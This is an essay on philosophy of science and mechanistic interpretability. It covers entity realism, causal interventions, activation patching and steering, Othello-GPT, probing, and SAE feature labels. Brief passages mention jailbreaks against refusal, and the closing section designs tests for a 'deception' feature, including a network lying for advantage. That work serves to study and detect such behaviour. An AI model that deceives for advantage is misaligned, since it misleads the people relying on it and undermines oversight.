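*Entity realism* is the view that we may believe in an entity once scientists can use it to produce effects in other things, even if we don't believe any particular theory about it. It is meant to answer doubts raised by the history of discarded theories. J. J. Thomson, Hendrik Lorentz, Niels Bohr and Robert Millikan described the electron differently, but in Ian Hacking's view they were all talking about the same thing.

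Hacking's most detailed example was PEGGY II, an electron gun built at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center in the late 1970s. It produced electrons whose spins mostly pointed the same way, and physicists scattered them off atomic nuclei to study the weak force between particles. In *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism*, Sidzińska quotes Hacking's 1982 remark that PEGGY II would still work even if the theory of electrons and light needed radical revision. Its designers relied on what he called "home truths", modest facts about electrons that physicists with different theories could share. He denied that he was inferring that electrons exist from the machine's success, since the designers had already relied on electrons to build it.

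Nancy Cartwright reached a similar position by considering how explanations work. She once attributed the yellow leaves on her lemon tree to water that had collected around it. That explanation can be correct only if the water is there, whereas a theoretical law might organise many facts without being true. She also held that causal explanations have their own test, the controlled experiment.

In *Cartwright, Causality, and Coincidence*, Mayo (1986) accepts that whatever causes something must exist, but argues that we still have to know when a causal explanation is correct. Her analogy is a photograph with a halo around someone's head. If the halo persists with different cameras and laboratories, a pinhole in the film box is not the cause, but a mirror or a stained-glass window might be. To single out one cause, researchers need a result that would be very improbable if any of the others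 were responsible. Mayo argues that judging how improbable it would be takes some theory about how the cause produces its effects.

### What cannot be manipulated, and what can be misdescribed

Nobody can manipulate a distant star. Shapere (1993), in *Discussion*, defends realism about gravitational lenses, which are massive objects that bend the light passing them, against Hacking's doubts. Sidzińska, following Robert Nola, replies that manipulation is sufficient for realism but not necessary. An entity realist can then leave the question of gravitational lenses open, though Hacking himself went further and thought astronomy could achieve only empirical adequacy. This reply preserves the manipulation criterion, but the criterion then cannot settle whether the objects studied in much of science are real.

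The argument from manipulation would face a more serious problem if people could manipulate things that do not exist. In the eighteenth century, Georg Stahl transformed substances by what he believed was adding or removing phlogiston. Benjamin Thompson, known as Count Rumford, used mirrors to direct "frigorific rays", which supposedly carried cold. Chemists and physicists no longer believe that phlogiston or frigorific rays exist, although the effects were real.

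Gelfert's main example is the *hole* in a semiconductor, a place where an electron is missing. When a neighbouring electron moves into the gap, the gap moves the other way, much as an empty seat moves along a row when people shift over. Holes behave like positively charged particles, and physicists can give such "quasi-particles" a spin and inject them from one material into another. Gelfert concludes that these quasi-particles pass Hacking's test but are really the collective behaviour of many electrons.

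Sidzińska answers that in all these cases the experimenters were manipulating something, even if they described it wrongly. In the nineteenth century Ignaz Semmelweis cut deaths from childbed fever by having doctors wash "cadaveric particles" off their hands. He had no theory of infection, and the particles were bacteria. This defence is reasonable, but it weakens the conclusion. Successful manipulation then supports belief in some cause, but doesn't show that the cause fits its description or is a single kind of thing. Stahl, for example, correctly believed that something changed in his furnace but misidentified it.

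The remaining objection is that one cannot manipulate an entity without a theory of it. Alan Musgrave argues that someone who believes in hobgoblins, but has no beliefs about what they are like or what they do, believes in nothing. Margaret Morrison doubts that home truths, the low-level generalisations about what entities do, can be separated from the theories they belong to. Sidzińska's pragmatist response is that scientists can use a theory to guide their actions without taking it to be true. Entity realists can also accept some home truths about electrons without accepting the rest of the theory. They do need some, because nobody would have sprayed the niobium ball without believing that electrons lower its charge.

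Manipulation is also not the only good evidence. Physicists had strong reasons to believe in electrons decades before PEGGY II.

### What counts as an intervention

An experimenter can correctly describe what they are manipulating and still be wrong about its effects, because they may change other things at the same time. Suppose storms follow 60% of low barometer readings but occur on only 10% of all days. If someone sets the needle at random, a storm will follow a low reading about 10% of the time, since atmospheric pressure drives both the needle and the weather. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, $P(\text{storm}\mid \text{low})=0.6$ but $P(\text{storm}\mid do(\text{low}))=0.1$.

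The philosopher James Woodward defined an *intervention* precisely enough to exclude misleading experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions for an intervention $I$ on a variable $X$, made to find out whether $X$ causes $Y$. In paraphrase:

1. $I$ alone sets the value of $X$, overriding its usual causes.
2. $I$ does not affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$.
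3. Nothing that causes $I$ also affects $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$.
4. $I$ leaves the other causes of $Y$ as they were, apart from any that lie between $X$ and $Y$.

Giving someone a pill breaks the second condition if taking any pill makes patients feel better, because recovery may then have nothing to do with the drug. The definition does not mention human action, so Woodward's account also applies to causes that people cannot manipulate. For example, a change in the moon's gravity could count as an intervention on the tides.

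An intervention is *fat-handed* if it changes several relevant variables at once, as thick fingers might press two piano keys. Suppose $Y=2X+5Z$, and an experimenter trying to raise $X$ by 1 also raises $Z$ by 1. $Y$ rises by 7, and the experimenter attributes the whole increase to $X$, whose real effect is only 2. This can easily happen in a neural network because directions in superposition are not quite perpendicular. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, moving an activation 10 units along one also moves it 3 units along the other.

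Eberhardt and Scheines distinguish hard interventions from soft ones in *Interventions and Causal Inference*. A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes, for example by assigning people's incomes by lottery. A soft intervention, such as giving everyone an extra $10,000 a year, leaves those causes in place and adds to their effect. Woodward's first condition requires a hard intervention.

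Interventions matter because different causal structures can produce identical records. Let $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ be quantities in a network, with $Y=3X$ in every run. If $Z=X+2Y$, then $Z$ always equals $7X$. But $Z$ could also equal $7X$ because it depends on $X$ alone. A probe that read $Y$ would predict $Z$ perfectly in both cases. If a researcher takes a run in which $X=1$ and changes $Y$ from 3 to 4, $Z$ rises from 7 to 9 in the first case and stays at 7 in the second.

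### Ablation, patching and steering

To ablate a direction $\mathbf{d}$ of length one from an activation $\mathbf{x}$, researchers subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{d}.$$

For $\mathbf{x}=(3,4)$ and $\mathbf{d}=(1,0)$, ablating the component of $\mathbf{x}$ along $\mathbf{d}$ leaves $(0,4)$. If that component is never zero in normal operation, the ablation may disrupt the network just because zero is an unusual value. Researchers therefore often substitute the component's average value. If the average is 2, the result is $(2,4)$.

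Activation patching takes four steps:

1. Run the network on a source text, such as "Rome is the capital of", and store its activations.
2. Run it on a base text, such as "Paris is the capital of", and record how strongly it favours "Italy" over "France".
3. Run the base text again, but at one layer and one token, overwrite the activation with the stored one.
4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and measure the preference again.

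Suppose the score for "Italy" minus the score for "France" is −4 on the base text, +4 on the source text and +2 after patching. The patch moved the score 6 of the 8 points, or 75% of the way. Researchers repeat this for each layer and token to see where the information about the city makes a difference. They can also patch only the part of an activation that lies along one direction, or compare the results of a series of patches with the predictions of an algorithm.

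Steering by an amount $\alpha$ gives $\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+\alpha\mathbf{d}$. This is a soft intervention, because the input still influences how far the activation points along $\mathbf{d}$. *Clamping* is the hard version. It fixes the reading at a value $s$ whatever the input:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+(s-\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{d}.$$

With $\mathbf{x}=(3,4)$, $\mathbf{d}=(1,0)$ and $s=10$, the result is $(10,4)$.

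Joshi and colleagues use a network's refusal to answer harmful requests to explain which claims such results justify. If a probe can predict refusals from the activations at some layer, refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations changes how often the network refuses, the activations affect refusal under the conditions tested. These results do not establish that researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals).

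### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the discs' current colours, which may have changed many times.

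In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network had eight layers, with activations of 512 numbers. It received lists of squares, such as A4 and H6, and had to predict the next move without being given the rules or a picture of the board. In new games its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memory could not account for this, because another version trained without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

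To test whether the network tracked the board, the researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the network's activations, were wrong on at least 20% of squares. Nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer, reduced the error rate to 1.7%. On a network with random weights, the nonlinear probes were wrong on about 25% of squares.

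The board was thus decodable, but the network might not have been using it. Li and colleagues tested this by editing it:

1. Take a partly played game with board $B$, and choose one disc to change, which gives a new board $B'$.
2. At a chosen layer, adjust the activation for the latest move until the probe reports $B'$. Each adjustment is $\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-\alpha\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\mathbf{x}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's report is from $B'$ and $\alpha$ sets the step size.
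3. Let the next layer compute, then repeat the adjustment there, and continue to the last layer. Without this, later layers would bring back information about the old board from earlier moves.
4. If $B'$ has $N$ legal moves, compare them with the network's top $N$ predictions.

They counted each illegal prediction and each missing legal move as one error. If $B'$ has eight legal moves and the top eight predictions include seven of them, that makes two errors. Without any edit, the average was about 2.7 errors, because changing a disc makes some moves legal and others illegal. The edits reduced the average to 0.12. They worked even on boards that no legal game could reach, so the network could not have been recalling positions from its training.

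*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a nonlinear probe, which has a layer of its own, might be computing the board from simpler information instead of reading it. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed this doubt by labeling squares "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". With these labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for black and white.

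Relabelling could make such a difference for a simple arithmetical reason. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and black to move is +1 and white to move is −1, then the colour of a disc is the product of the two numbers, with +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, and no weighted sum gives the right colour in all four cases, but a nonlinear probe can learn the product.

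The new labels also allowed much simpler edits. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square at every layer. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction. Over 1,000 test cases for each kind of edit, the average errors were:

| Change to the board | No edit | Li and colleagues' method | Adding a direction |
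|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Since each wrong prediction counts as two errors, an average of 0.10 means about one wrong prediction in every twenty positions. This accuracy is much stronger evidence than a change in behaviour alone, because random damage would also alter the network's moves but would be unlikely to make them fit the rules for a specific new board. The result resembles the niobium experiment, since researchers used the board directions to produce effects elsewhere that they could predict.

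### Later work on Othello-GPT

Some of the original probe results now look weaker. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a baseline of how well one could predict the board by recording where players placed discs and ignoring every flip. The linear black-and-white probe did worse than this baseline, so knowledge of placement alone is enough to explain its accuracy. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. It must therefore reflect the flips, which are the hard part of keeping track of the board.

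Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven types of language model on Othello and found that the models learned similar board features. Using an unsupervised method, the researchers recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. These results make it less likely that the board representation is peculiar to one network, but only the edits to that representation show that the network's moves depend on it.

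If researchers have to edit the network's representation of the board at every layer, it is unclear where that representation is, and they may be forcing an answer on the network. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that Li and colleagues' edits also had some effect when made at a single layer. It compares the activations to scratch paper on which several layers gradually build up the board while other layers are already using it. On that account, one layer may be enough to detect the board, but controlling it can require edits at several.

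According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the usual account is that the network updates the board and then works out the legal moves from it. Nanda and colleagues had already complicated this account by comparing the layer at which the probes first got all 64 squares right with the layer at which the network's predictions first matched the legal moves. From about the middle of the game onwards, the moves were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board was, and this became more common towards the end.

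They suggest that a simpler rule may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But when they edited the board in 1,000 late positions, the average error was only 0.112. The network's moves depend on the board even late in the game, but the two-step account leaves out part of how it chooses them.

### The bridge direction at ten times its maximum

The Othello edits moved activations towards other boards, and their effects were tested against exact predictions. The best-known steering experiment on a large network used a more extreme intervention. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers clamped the Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its highest normal strength. When asked about its physical form, the network usually replied that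 it had none. With the direction clamped, it wrote "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour and suspension cables. It also brought conversations on other topics back to the bridge.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the direction is a "causal lever" that the network uses to produce its output. The experiment shows that researchers can change the output by strengthening the direction. It is less clear whether the network uses the direction in the same way when it processes ordinary text, because ordinary text never makes the direction as strong as it was in the experiment.

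Suppose the direction's normal maximum is 10, and a neuron in a later layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.2s-5)$ from its strength $s$. At $s=10$ the sum is −3, so the neuron outputs zero. At $s=100$ it outputs 15. Clamping the strength at 100 would then produce a large effect through a neuron that stays inactive on ordinary text. Overlap between directions causes a similar problem. If another direction has a cosine of 0.05 with the bridge direction, the bridge direction normally shifts the reading along it by at most 0.5, which later layers might ignore. Clamping shifts it by 5, which could be enough to make the intervention fat-handed despite the small overlap.

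The content of the output is still informative. The network wrote fluently about one particular bridge, whereas we might expect an arbitrary disturbance of that size to produce nonsense or repeated references to something else. The direction's effect on later layers evidently has to do with the bridge, but exactly what the direction represents remains an open question.

Smaller interventions would give better evidence of what it normally does. Researchers could vary its strength within the usual range and check whether the effect grows steadily. They could also switch it off while the network answers questions about the bridge. If the answers hardly changed, the network would have to be relying on something else or compensating for the loss.

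### Can a successful patch be an illusion?

A patch can mislead even when every value it copies comes from ordinary text. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described an "interpretability illusion" in which patching along a direction changes the output as expected, but through a *dormant pathway*, which could affect the output but normally carries no information about the property.

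For example, suppose a toy network's activation has three numbers, $(a,b,c)$, and its output is $2b+c$. For French text $a$ and $c$ are both 1, for English text both are −1, and $b$ is always 0. The output is therefore 1 for French and −1 for English, and it is determined entirely by $c$. The number $a$ also indicates the language, but it has no effect on the output. The output would change if $b$ did, but $b$ never varies.

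Now patch from French to English along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which mixes $a$ and $b$. The reading along this direction is $-1/\sqrt2$ for English and $1/\sqrt2$ for French. To make the English activation match, the patch has to add $\sqrt2$ times the direction, which is $(1,1,0)$:

$$(-1,0,-1)+(1,1,0)=(0,1,-1),\qquad 2\times1+(-1)=1.$$

The output is now exactly what it would be for French text, but the patch changed it through $b$, which carries no information about language. A researcher might wrongly conclude from this output that the network represents language along this direction. Patching $a$ or $b$ alone leaves the output at −1, while patching $c$ alone changes it to 1. Makelov and colleagues reported this kind of illusion in real networks, and also showed a case in which patching along a direction worked as it should.

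Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that explanations most researchers would regard as good can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They also argued that the examples in real networks resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. In their view, a direction that lets researchers predict and control what the network does belongs in a causal explanation, even if part of the direction is normally inactive.

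The mixed direction is fine for changing the toy network's output. But it is wrong to claim that the network uses this direction to tell French from English, because the network would give the same answers without $a$. Patching the parts of a direction separately can reveal this kind of error. A direction with an inactive part may still be a good explanation if the active part carries the information by itself.

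### Repair after damage

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. Suppose one component adds 5 points to the score of the right answer and a later one adds 1. If researchers ablate the first and the later one then adds 4, the total falls from 6 to 4. That drop of 2 is less than half of the 5 points the first component was contributing.

Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda ablated attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, and found that later components partly made up for the loss, by amounts that varied with the input (cited in Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*). Because of this compensation, called *self-repair*, a small effect after ablation is weak evidence that a component does little.

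Hu and colleagues compare this with experiments on zebra finches. When researchers suddenly silenced one area of the birds' brains, their singing broke down at once. When they permanently destroyed the same area, the birds sang badly for a time, then recovered. Sudden silencing had disturbed other areas further along the pathway, so the immediate effect overstated the silenced area's role in singing.

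The comparison is imperfect because the finches recovered over time, whereas a network's weights stay fixed during the experiment and its later layers compensate within the same run. But in both cases, the measured effect combines what the missing part did with how the rest of the system reacted to its absence.

### Causal relevance and causal role

Hu and colleagues distinguish between a network component's causal relevance and its causal role. A component is *causally relevant* to a behaviour if changing it changes the behaviour. Its *causal role* is the particular job it does. For example, removing the fuse from a radio stops the music, so the fuse is causally relevant, but its role is not to decode the signal. Ablation, patching and steering can establish that a component is relevant without settling which of several accounts of its role is correct.

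To narrow these down, Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component is supposed to perform, then predicting which later quantities should change, how they should change, and which should stay the same. Combining interventions can also help, as in an experiment they describe on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, the activity of neurons on both sides of the brain predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to its earlier course. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Silencing one side alone would have shown only that the activity could recover, but comparing the two results suggested that the intact side was restoring the other.

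Othello-GPT comes closest to meeting this standard. If the network uses its board directions to calculate legal moves, changing one disc should change the legality of specific moves without affecting the others, and Nanda and colleagues found that it does. Their late-game results also show that this account is incomplete, because the network sometimes gets the moves right before it gets the whole board right. The bridge experiment provides much less evidence about the direction's role. The direction's label predicts that the network will write more about the bridge, but this would happen whether the direction normally identifies the bridge in a text, recalls facts about it or makes the word "bridge" more likely to come next.

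## Whether an internal state represents what its label says

Steering can show that a direction has effects, but the direction may still have the wrong name. To call it "coffee" is to claim that it represents coffee. In machine learning, "representation" often means no more than "activation". Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the word in a stronger sense that comes from the philosophy of cognitive science, and gives three conditions for an activation to represent a property during a task:

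1. *Information.* The activation carries information about the property.
2. *Use.* The system uses that information to perform the task.
3. *Misrepresentation.* The activation can get the property wrong.

The last condition is there because people use representations to explain failures as well as successes. Suppose a language network wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. Perhaps it represented "waltzes" as a verb, but that explanation works only if an internal state can stand for "verb" when the word is a noun. Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt all three for interpretability.

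### Two shapes and two faces

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) applies the conditions to a small puzzle. Someone sees two shapes and two faces, and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple algorithm sets $S$ to 1 if the shapes match and 0 if they don't, sets $F$ to 1 if the faces have the same expression and 0 if they don't, and answers "yes" when $S=F$.

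| Shapes | Faces | $S$ | $F$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diamond, diamond | smile, smile | 1 | 1 | yes |
| diamond, circle | smile, frown | 0 | 0 | yes |
| diamond, diamond | smile, frown | 1 | 0 | no |
| diamond, circle | smile, smile | 0 | 1 | no |

$F$ carries information about the faces, because it is 1 exactly when their expressions match. We can tell that the algorithm uses this information because changing only $F$ from 1 to 0 in the top row changes the answer from "yes" to "no". After this change, $F$ misrepresents the faces, since it indicates different expressions although both faces are smiling, and the answer is wrong.

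In a neural network, the state that represents a property may be spread over several neurons. Suppose a network compares the expressions of two faces, $x_3$ and $x_4$, where 1 is a smile and 0 is a frown. One neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4)$ and another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3)$. Their outputs are $(0,0)$ when the expressions match, $(1,0)$ for a smile followed by a frown, and $(0,1)$ for a frown followed by a smile. The pair represents whether the expressions match, but neither neuron does so alone, because each outputs zero for one of the mismatches as well as for every match.

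Real networks make mistakes, which complicates the choice of label. Suppose a network solves the puzzle except that it treats one odd pair of different faces as the same. Under the natural label, "same expression", the state misrepresents that pair, but under the label "same expression, or this odd pair", it is never wrong. Geiger and colleagues grant that the second label fits the network more exactly, but suggest that the first may still explain more, because it is simpler or because the larger system treats the odd response as an error to correct. So whether a state misrepresents anything can depend on whether we prefer a simple label to a perfectly accurate one.

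A label can also be too broad. If the network solves the puzzle with faces but not with arrows pointing up or down, $F$ represented at best the sameness of facial expressions, not sameness in general.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's conditions make representation relative to a task, which limits how far any claim about representation generalises. It also drops the misrepresentation condition as unnecessary for diagnosing whether a state represents something. That may be right as philosophy, but the condition is useful in practice because it requires anyone who proposes a label to say which inputs would count as errors.

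### What a probe shows

Researchers usually test the information condition with a probe:

1. Choose a property, such as part of speech, and collect words with known labels.
2. Run the network on the text and record its activation for each word at one layer.
3. Train a classifier to predict the labels from some of the activations.
4. Measure its accuracy on the rest, and compare that with always guessing the most common label.

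A probe's high accuracy shows that the information can be decoded from the activations. But as with the probes on random networks, the accuracy may come from what the probe learned rather than from what the network represents. A powerful enough probe can learn which words are nouns as long as the activations still identify each word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 part-of-speech tags, so that "cat" might always have tag 12 and "ran" tag 31. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising words. They called the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones the probe's *selectivity*. Their results for the language network ELMo were:

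| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate, but the largest one can memorise nearly anything, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

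*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for being unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so a probe that only memorises each word's tag does best. Selectivity therefore roughly indicates a probe's capacity but doesn't measure how much linguistic information the network encodes.

### Encoded but not needed

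Even a selective probe can find information that the network doesn't need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one group of networks, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A second group was trained on the same amount of data in mixed tenses. The researchers then probed both groups for tense, using new sentences on which guessing would be right half the time. With one architecture, the probe scored 82.8% on the past-tense network and 82.9% on the other.

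Most of this information came from earlier training on other text, which had produced the list of numbers the networks started with for each word. When the researchers started with random lists instead, the probe's accuracy on a network of the same type, trained on the full data, fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. A network can pick up a property incidentally, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the network relies on that property.

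In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it. They trained a linear probe to detect the property in BERT's final activations, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe could beat guessing the most common label, then had BERT predict words from the edited activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

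| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Words correct before removal (%) | After removal (%) | After random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

BERT evidently relied on information correlated with part of speech. When the researchers supplied the correct part of speech again and retrained the final step, accuracy recovered to 97.3%, which suggests that the removal had destroyed little else that mattered. The starts of phrases were easy to decode, but removing them did not lower accuracy. BERT may have used them in earlier layers. They may also matter more in its normal task of predicting hidden words, where removing them lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than random deletion did.

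### How researchers test use now

Control tasks are still in use, and the reference work *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. Researchers now adapt the controls to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a chain of written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. To rule this out, the study trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the average margin was about 0.26 with the language model Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 with Llama 3.1 8B.

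A more serious problem with removal tests is that researchers often delete only the one direction a probe found and then check whether the network gets worse. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang 2026) shows that this usually leaves the information in place. Suppose a network stores the same fact $y$ twice, as $(y,y)$, and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that number leaves $(0,y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second just as well. The network's performance collapses if it also reads the first number and doesn't change if it reads the second, so neither result shows whether the network needs $y$.

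Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In one network, deleting the probe's direction reduced accuracy on brackets by about a third, yet a refitted probe still read the depth perfectly. In another, which tracked whether a string contained an odd number of ones, a refitted probe scored 0.988, compared with 0.987 before the deletion. Jiang then repeated the deletions until no linear probe beat chance. This reduced the accuracy of two larger, pretrained networks by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Some of these representations had looked useless when only one direction was deleted. The method only removes what linear probes can find, so a property that the network encodes nonlinearly could remain.

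*Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how several fields talk about representation, distinguishes information that a system could use from information that it does use. Probes show that a system could use the information, and removing it can show that the system does. Both methods start with a property the researcher has chosen, whereas an SAE produces a direction first and someone then has to label it.

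### How an SAE feature gets its label

A dictionary can have millions of features, so researchers usually have a language model label each one from the passages that activate it most strongly. They then score the label by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other passages.

Checking a feature's label against the passages that suggested it would be circular, because the label was written to fit them. Using other passages helps, but the check is biased in the same way if they are also among those that activate the feature most strongly. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 passages, the 100 with the strongest activation are all about coffee, and a language model labels the feature "coffee". The label is right for all 100, but suppose only 600 of the 1,000 mention coffee, out of 2,000 in the whole collection that do. The label then fits 60% of the passages on which the feature is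 active, and the feature is active on only 30% of the passages that mention coffee.

Testing on weaker activations would reveal the first shortfall. The second is harder to notice because random passages on which the feature is inactive will rarely mention coffee, so a scorer given the label "coffee" will correctly predict no activation on nearly all of them.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for this second kind of failure. They took features from an SAE with about a million directions, trained on the language network Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated the feature and asked for 10 new ones of the same kind. A feature's *sensitivity* is the fraction of the new passages on which it is active. They left the label out of the request, so a bad label could not cause low sensitivity.

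Most features did well. But of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. To check whether the new passages were a fair test, people compared them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of those that had activated it.

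The 82 are only about 6% of the interpretable features, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded the most doubtful features from the sample. They kept 2,061 of 10,000, dropping rare features and those that stopped responding to shortened passages. They also found that larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity. One known cause of low sensitivity is *absorption*, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases a general one would cover. For example, an SAE with a feature for the name "Lily" can activate one fewer direction for that name by learning "women's names other than Lily" instead of "women's names".

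The test does not use labels, so a feature can pass it even if its label is too broad. In early trials, new passages were less likely to activate the feature when the request included the automatic label, apparently because some labels were too broad.

### The coffee feature that responds to coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined the feature labels in published SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer had about 32,000 features, with labels written by the language model o4-mini. They began with a feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", which behaved as the label suggested. It responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and responded more strongly the more closely a text related to coffee. When they strengthened the feature, Llama completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead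 of a margarita.

A feature in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee", but it responded to the token "coff", which occurs in both "coffee" and "coffin". The researchers gave the network a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something. The network normally wrote "coffin", but when they suppressed the feature, it used other words such as "casket".

One could describe this feature as representing coffee and activating on coffins by mistake, or as representing "coff" and activating correctly on both. Geiger and colleagues described this choice, but here the steering result helps to decide it. Suppressing the feature replaced the word "coffin" with "casket" and left the funeral intact, as one would expect if later layers use the direction as part of a spelling. If they used it to represent coffee, there would be no reason to expect that replacement. The intervention was strong,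 so the result is not conclusive, but "coff" explains both what activates the feature and what the feature does.

Other labels failed in different ways. A feature labelled "Morocco" also responded to "morsel" and "morals". One labelled as exposure to "hazards or influential experiences" also responded to photographic exposure. One for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was active on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" alone. A feature labelled as about climate change was active on more than 96% of tokens.

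The labels were also a poor guide to the differences between similar features. Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten phrases to fit each label, such as "Cold brew" for one about wine and coffee, and measured how strongly all five features responded. The feature with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five sets of phrases, compared with an average of one expected by chance.

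Ronge and colleagues selected their examples by hand, and several features they examined did match their labels, including one for regret and sadness. Their study therefore shows that plausible labels can be badly wrong, but not how often. It also gives researchers a reason to test labels on near misses, such as coffins, which a random sample of text will seldom include.

### Testing a "deception" label

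Near misses matter most for a label such as "deception", since many harmless things resemble deception. Suppose a feature with that label actually detects false statements. If a researcher tests it on 100 lies and 100 honest, correct answers, it will classify all 200 correctly. If she replaces the correct answers with honest mistakes, it will be active on all 200 and score 50%, no better than guessing.

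A discriminating test needs cases in which deception and its usual companions come apart. Psychologists ask much the same of their tests under the name of discriminant validity. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) separates deceptive intent from being incorrect, hallucinating, and saying something known to be false without meaning to deceive. A set of test cases might look like this:

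| Case | Should a "deception" feature be active? | What the case helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A sincere answer that is wrong | No | It detects falsehood |
| An accurate essay about fraud | No | It detects the topic |
| A villain's lie in a story the user requested | No | It detects lying as part of a role |
| A lie the network tells to gain an advantage | Yes | It misses deception that nobody asked for |
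| True statements chosen to mislead | Yes | It only detects falsehood |

The label also requires evidence that the network uses the feature to deceive. Weakening the feature should reduce deception more than weakening a random direction does, and should leave the network able to write the essay and the story. If the network stopped lying only because its text became incoherent, that would not support the label.

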